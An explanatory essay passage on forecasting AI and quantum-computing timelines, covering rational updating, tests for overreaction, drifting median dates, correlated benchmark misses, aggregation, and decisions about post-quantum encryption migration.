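The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the two possible later probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is. Suppose a forecaster gives the 2040 machine a 30% chance, and a company is about to test a new form of error correction that the forecaster thinks is 40% likely to work. If success would raise the forecast to 60% and failure would lower it to 10%, the average is 30% and the forecaster is consistent. If failure would instead leave it at 30%, the average is 42%, and today's forecast should already be 42%.

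The rule fixes only the average revision, so one direction can still be more likely than the other. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of someone who thought in January 2022 that Emmanuel Macron was 60% likely to win that year's French presidential election. This person should expect the next piece of news to favour Macron. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. The rise must then be twice as likely as the fall, because the fall is twice as large. Most of the time, such a forecaster will produce a record of small, steady rises without making any mistake.

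Questions with a deadline show the same effect. One reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* described a bet on rolling at least one zero in ten days, with one roll a day of a ten-sided die. The chance is 65% at the start, 61% after one failure, 41% after five and 10% after nine. Each day the forecast has a 10% chance of jumping to 100% and a 90% chance of falling a little. Anyone who looks only at the runs without a zero will see forecasters lower the chance every day.

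The article checks about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus for momentum, meaning that a rise one day makes another rise more likely the next. It finds the reverse on most questions, probably because forecasts with few contributors are noisy and the noise corrects itself. The busiest questions had slight momentum, which disappeared within two days. This is good evidence that the site's crowd doesn't lag behind the news by days, but it doesn't show whether forecasters lag by years on questions about human-level AI.

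### A test for changing one's mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast would have been. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. A rational forecaster's total movement should, on average, equal the fall in uncertainty. If people keep changing their forecasts without becoming any surer, their forecasts move too much.

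The chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%, where the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16 in both cases. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

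They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, close to what the theory requires. On this evidence, ordinary forecasters change their minds too readily, which is not what one would expect if they were slow to accept that a technology is arriving.

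However, the test is badly suited to a run of revisions in one direction, because it is designed to detect a tendency to drift back toward 50%. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who started at 60% when the right starting point was 50%. Even with 100 series of forecasts, the test detected the error only 6% of the time, barely more than its 5% false alarm rate. A simple test for average drift detected it 52% of the time with 100 series, but only 11% with ten. Augenblick and Rabin also show that one series of very small steps can never prove a forecaster irrational.

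Changes in forecast dates are harder still to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however odd, could be the likely result of rational reasoning if nobody knows how widely the quantity can vary. A series of ever-earlier dates is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster reasons badly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists such dates for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario. His median date for human-level AI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 in December 2022.

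The first two of those medians are rough conversions from the probabilities he had given for 2040, 30% and then 40%. The rule against predictable revision applies to these percentages, but two from one person are far too few to test it.

### A median date can stay ten years away

The rule does not apply to median dates. Suppose an event has a constant chance of 6.9% a year, spread evenly through the year. The chance that it has not happened after t years is e^(−0.069t), which falls to one half after ten years, so the median date is ten years away. If those ten years pass without the event, nothing about the next ten has changed, and the median is ten years away again. Here is the forecast of someone who starts in 2026 and never changes their view of the yearly chance:

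| Year reached without the event | Chance that it happens by 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 2036 |
| 2031 | 29% | 2041 |
| 2036 | 0% | 2046 |
| 2056 | 0% | 2066 |

The chance that the event happens by 2036 obeys the rule, even though it keeps falling until then if the event doesn't happen. In 2026 there is a 29% chance that the event happens within five years, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 71% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the forecast to 29%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as the 2026 forecast. The median date predictably moves later in every year without the event.

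Valsorda recalls a joke that quantum computers had been ten years away for thirty years. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and adds up to 50% over ten years, the probability of thirty years without one is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The joke is therefore weak evidence that the people who kept saying "ten years" were unreasonable. But someone who had been sure that nothing would happen for thirty years gave that outcome eight times as much probability, and deserves credit.

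A forecaster's median date can also move earlier more often than later even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose a technique has a 60% chance of working. If it works, the machine arrives in the 2030s, and if it fails, the machine arrives in the 2060s, with every year in the decade equally likely. The median date is then early 2038. News that the technique works, which has a 60% chance of coming, moves the median about three years earlier, to the start of 2035. News that it fails moves the median nearly 27 years later. The mean has no such tendency to move earlier on average. It is 2047 before the news and either 2035 or 2065 afterwards, and the average of those two dates, weighted by their probabilities, is also 2047.

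### Ten early results out of twelve

Events that have happened are better evidence of bias than revisions to forecasts. If a forecaster's medians are well calibrated and the events are independent, the chance that at least ten of twelve arrive before their median dates is 79 in 4,096, or 1.9%. That chance doubles to 3.9% if at least ten late arrivals would have seemed just as striking.

If the forecast errors share a cause, such as one unforeseen advance that decides all twelve results, the results amount to a single observation, and the chance that they all beat their medians is 50%. Most real cases lie between this and full independence. In the table, the hidden cause is equally likely to be present or absent, so each result on its own still has an even chance of being early.

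| Link between the twelve results | Chance that ten or more are early |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| Weak: each is 70% likely to be early if the cause is present, 30% if not | 13% |
| Strong: 90% if present, 10% if not | 44% |
| Complete | 50% |

How far a forecaster should change their mind also depends on whether the results are independent. Suppose they consider only two possibilities, that their medians are sound or that their medians are so late that 75% of events come early. If the results are independent, ten early results out of twelve favour the late medians by a factor of 14. If all twelve amount to a single early observation, the factor is 1.5, and a forecaster who began undecided should be only 60% sure that the medians are late.

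Of the twelve AI test-score forecasts with a published median and a result, nine were too low. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of nine or more low forecasts would be 7.3%, which is suggestive but not compelling. The results were also strongly linked, which weakens the evidence further. Better language models were behind most of the large misses, while the same people's forecasts for two vision tests, due on the same day, came close. Grouped by cause and year, the misses probably amount to two or three separate surprises.

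Lewis suggests checking calibration, which requires forecasts on many questions. If events given an 80% chance happen clearly more than 80% of the time, the forecasters are too timid. If only their later forecasts on each question are too timid, they are updating too slowly on news. Lewis guesses that less able forecasters are usually too confident instead, and react too strongly to recent events.

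### Start from a trend, then check what drives it

The simplest correction is to start from the measured trend and depart from it only for a stated reason. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a rule that extended current trends did as well as the individual forecasters. For energy costs, similar rules were more accurate than the experts, though they were also usually too pessimistic. Starting from the trend prevents the mistake of expecting less progress than has already become normal.

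The tournament also shows how discussion can spread an error and lead a group away from a trend. Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023 that experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. The blog's own forecast was that a run would pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader of the tournament's report, the experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Another reader suspected that superforecasters defer too much to each other.

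Forecasters also have to choose a trend that leads to the event they want to predict. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues criticised their own earlier method, which used METR's time horizons to predict when a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI coding tools. They wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They added estimates based on other measurements, but any trend needs a threshold, and they still have to choose it by judgement.

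When several sources of progress multiply, forecasters should forecast each one separately and give a range, instead of the fixed rates that Ajeya Cotra used in 2020. For example, Gidney's design needs 10,000 times as many qubits as Google's Willow has. That gap closes in 7.7 years if the number of qubits doubles every year and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of 1.65 a year. If hardware might instead grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 a year, and the requirement might shrink by a factor of 1.2 to 2, the gap closes in 5.9 years with both rates at the top of their ranges and 14.1 years with both at the bottom.

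The range extends less than two years on the early side and more than six on the late side, so a forecaster who gives a single date with an equal margin on either side will put too much weight on very early dates or too little on late ones. Multiplying factors together also fails when they overlap. For improvements to language models, multiplying the separate gains gave nearly three times the true total.

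### Link the questions, and leave room for early dates

A forecaster who suspects a common cause can estimate how likely that cause is, then forecast each event twice, with and without it. With the strong link in the table, an early first result makes the cause 90% likely. Each of the other eleven events then has an 82% chance of coming early (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), up from 50%. With the weak link, the chance rises only to 58%. A late first result should lower the chance by the same amount, to 18% with the strong link or 42% with the weak one.

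Nobody seems to have tested whether people who forecast this way do better. The case for it rests on the record of forecasters who didn't. AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 gave distant dates for essay-writing and other language skills just after two much stronger language models had appeared. Each new result should have changed their forecasts for the results still to come.

Widening the early tail means giving more probability to surprisingly early dates. The superforecasters gave an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Over many such questions, answering 8.6% gives a better average Brier score than answering 2.3% only if the events happen more than 5.45% of the time (the midpoint), or about one time in 18. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events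 that then didn't happen. Widening the early tail for all of them would have reduced accuracy, so the evidence supports doing it for AI abilities but not for technology in general.

AI forecasting systems need a different correction. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that language models keep their probabilities too close to 50%, so an event that is 85% likely may get a forecast of 60%. The researchers corrected this by moving each probability away from 50% along a fitted curve. Squaring the odds, a simple version of this correction, turns 60% into 69% and 90% into 99%.

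The same correction would turn the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the olympiad medal into about 0.06%. It improves forecasts that are too cautious but makes overconfident ones much worse, so forecasters should measure which fault theirs have before adopting it.

### Revising often and averaging

Several groups now revise their forecasts often as a matter of policy, which keeps the forecasts current but gives people more chances to overreact. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Forecasters should therefore revise less than seems right after minor news and more than seems right after a rare, clear result. The record in AI fits this pattern. People who had just seen one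 impressive announcement forecast too high a score on a mathematics test, while researchers hardly reacted to a whole generation of better language models.

Sarma and colleagues propose deciding in advance which results should prompt a rethink. For example, if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or AI does more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any assumption that human-level AI is far away. Such a list makes it harder to explain away strong evidence and gives forecasters a reason to ignore most other results.

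Averaging has the best record of all the corrections. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament by about one standard deviation. Alur and colleagues found that averaging many runs also helped their automated forecasting system, since a single run could miss a key fact or follow an odd opinion. A language model that read all the forecasts and chose a final answer did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A model that looked up the facts on which the runs disagreed did slightly better than the average.

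On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market's own prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. Adding a weaker forecast to a stronger one can therefore improve accuracy if their mistakes differ. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares, which is why the tournament's medians for AI were still too low.

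### Giving more weight to people with a good record

Being ahead of the crowd is a poor sign of skill. Lewis describes a case where a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance and one forecaster gives each 99%. Nine happen. As evidence comes in, the crowd's forecasts on those nine rise toward the lone forecaster's, so the lone forecaster seems to have been right early nine times out of ten. But the lone forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the extra penalty for the one failure outweighs the small gains on the other nine.

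People who gave early dates for AI may be in that position, or they may understand the subject better. Their scores on a long list of questions would help show which. Forecasters should also be judged on their records in the subject being forecast. Alur and colleagues cite research showing that skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and the tournament results fit this. Its experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology, so weighting everyone by their AI record would have made the climate forecasts less accurate.

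### What happened to people who corrected

Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts are the best example of a successful correction. In 2021 he expected even lower scores on the MATH test than the paid forecasters in his contest did. A year later he raised his forecasts, and the results landed near the middle of the range he expected. The contest forecasters and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament kept underestimating scores on MMLU.

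Planned Obsolescence warned in 2023 that many experts would soon be surprised again. Knowing about the earlier mistakes did not prevent it from repeating them, and in 2026 it judged its own software forecasts too conservative within weeks of publishing them.

Other forecasters overcorrected. The Metaculus crowd's later forecast for MATH in 2023 was nearly seven points too high. The median FrontierMath forecast made after OpenAI announced o3 was about 10% above the result, although the median of all forecasts was very slightly below it. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates several years later, then moved them earlier again within months, though nobody can yet say which revision was the mistake.

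A simple calculation shows what a blanket correction would have done. The contestants' four forecasts for June 2022 were 11.6 points too low on average. Here are the seven later forecasts of percentage scores, as people made them and with 11.6 points added:

| Forecast | Result | Original error | Error with 11.6 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2023 | 86.4% | 13.9 | 2.3 |
| MATH, 2023 | 69.6% | 6.7 | 18.3 |
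| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 80.9% | 7.1 | 18.7 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 82% | 20 | 8.4 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 72.6% | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40.7% | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | at least 33% | 19 | 7.4 |
| Average | | 11.4 | 9.6 |

The correction would have improved four forecasts and worsened three, with an average gain of less than two points. Seven results from a handful of causes are weak evidence, but they suggest that routinely forecasting higher helps little compared with knowing why a particular test is about to be beaten.

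### Whether a short-run record says anything about the long run

Forecasts for next year can be scored soon, but the ones that matter most are for decades ahead. The 2022 tournament was meant partly to connect the two. Its organisers compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions that have resolved with how worried they were about threats to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-run scores don't show whose long-run view to adopt.

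That result concerns what accurate forecasters believe about the long run, and nobody knows yet whether those beliefs are right. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer to one question will be weak evidence, but together the 2030 questions will allow the first direct comparison of the same people's accuracy over two or three years and over eight.

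Skill at short-run forecasting is probably only loosely linked to skill at long-run forecasting. Among the technology forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored, nearly 40% of those looking up to ten years ahead were right, compared with 14% of those looking further ahead. Short-run forecasts depend mostly on knowing the current trend, and long-run ones depend more on judging when it will end.

### Decisions that need no precise date

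People often ask for a date when they only need to know whether to act. Michele Mosca devised an inequality to help with that decision in the change to quantum-resistant encryption. If the time data must stay secret plus the time needed to replace the encryption is longer than the time until Q-Day, some data will become readable while it still matters. Attackers can store messages for later, so data remains exposed until the organisation finishes the replacement.

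Suppose an organisation needs five years to change its systems and has records that must stay secret for ten years. The last message it sends under the old encryption must stay secret until 15 years from now, so the organisation is safe only if Q-Day is more than 15 years away. The rough estimate of the risk given here ranges from the pessimistic to the optimistic average in Mosca and Piani's 2024 survey.

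| Secrecy needed | Time to migrate | Total | Chance of a code-breaking machine within that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5 years | 5–14% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 19–34% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 15 years | 39–62% |

The top row applies to digital signatures. A signature proves who sent something at the time, and a forger must already have the quantum computer, so copying old signatures in advance gains nothing. In the bottom row, waiting would be hard to defend whether the true chance is 39% or 62%. The table exaggerates the risk in one respect, since data is exposed only if an attacker has copied and kept it.

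According to MeriTalk, a June 2026 memo tells US federal agencies to protect the secrecy of their most important systems by the end of 2030 and to migrate the rest by 2035. For example, a message sent over one of the remaining systems in late 2035 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if Q-Day comes after 2045.

Valsorda argues that even a small chance of harm can justify acting. An organisation should act when that chance multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of acting. If a break-in would cost 100 times as much as migrating early, any chance above 1% is enough. Expert estimates of 5% and 14% then lead to the same decision, and a better forecast would not change it. Valsorda adds that cryptographers are used to far stricter limits. A reviewer once objected to a scheme that gave an attacker one chance in 537 million of success after an enormous amount of work, and Valsorda agreed,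 because the usual target is one in 4.3 billion.

The argument depends on the ratio of loss to cost. If the loss is only ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%, which lies inside the experts' range, so the decision again depends on the forecast. It also depends on whether an organisation can wait and still act in time. One that can replace its signatures in a few months loses little by watching the hardware for another year, but one that needs seven years cannot safely wait.

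Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They compare planning for human-level AI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which governments prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. They also separate decisions by the evidence each one needs, so investment in research can continue whatever the date, while help for displaced workers can follow observed changes in the job market. A participant in *Broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety work planned for early dates is usually still useful if the technology comes late, but that work planned for late dates is less likely to be useful if it comes early. The participant cites only experience, and puts a 50% chance on full automation of AI research within five years, so someone who expects later dates may find the early plans more wasteful.

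### The cost of moving too soon

Acting early can also do harm, because the replacement may be worse than what it replaces. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that people often overstate how close a code-breaking machine is and overlook the drawbacks of migrating too early. The new methods are slower, and their software may contain mistakes. The paper still recommends immediately replacing the encryption on data that must stay secret for a long time, because attackers are already collecting it. It objects to treating signatures and everything else as equally urgent.

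Because of the attack on the proposed signature method HAWK, anyone who had rushed to adopt its smallest version would have exchanged a danger in the 2030s for one in 2026. The theoretical attack of November 2026 on the mathematics behind the approved standards is far less serious. But Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cites the engineer Keegan Ryan's remark that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist. The new methods will therefore have been tested less than RSA was, however long people wait.

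A hybrid reduces the risk by using two methods together, so an attacker has to break both. Suppose that over some period there is a 5% chance that a quantum computer breaks the old method and a 2% chance that someone finds a way to break the new one on an ordinary computer. If the two events are independent, the chance of both happening is 0.1%. Pairing the new method with RSA or elliptic curves doesn't protect against a quantum attack on the new one, because a machine large enough for that attack would break the old method too. Only a second quantum-resistant method, based on different mathematics, would help.

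Cryptographers disagree about whether hybrids are worth the delay. In April 2026 Valsorda supported them for agreeing on secret keys, where they are easy to add, but opposed them for signatures. A draft standard for combined signatures already had 18 key types, and he thought working out how to handle them would take too much time away from the migration. He recommended the smallest version of the approved signature standard, used alone. In November the CIRG panel encouraged hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations and advised choosing the highest security level that each application can support.

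Both positions allow for error in the date, but CIRG's also covers the chance that the replacement method is wrong, because the panel wants organisations to design systems that let them replace any one method quickly. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that a good measure of readiness is how fast an organisation can respond when the recommended methods change.
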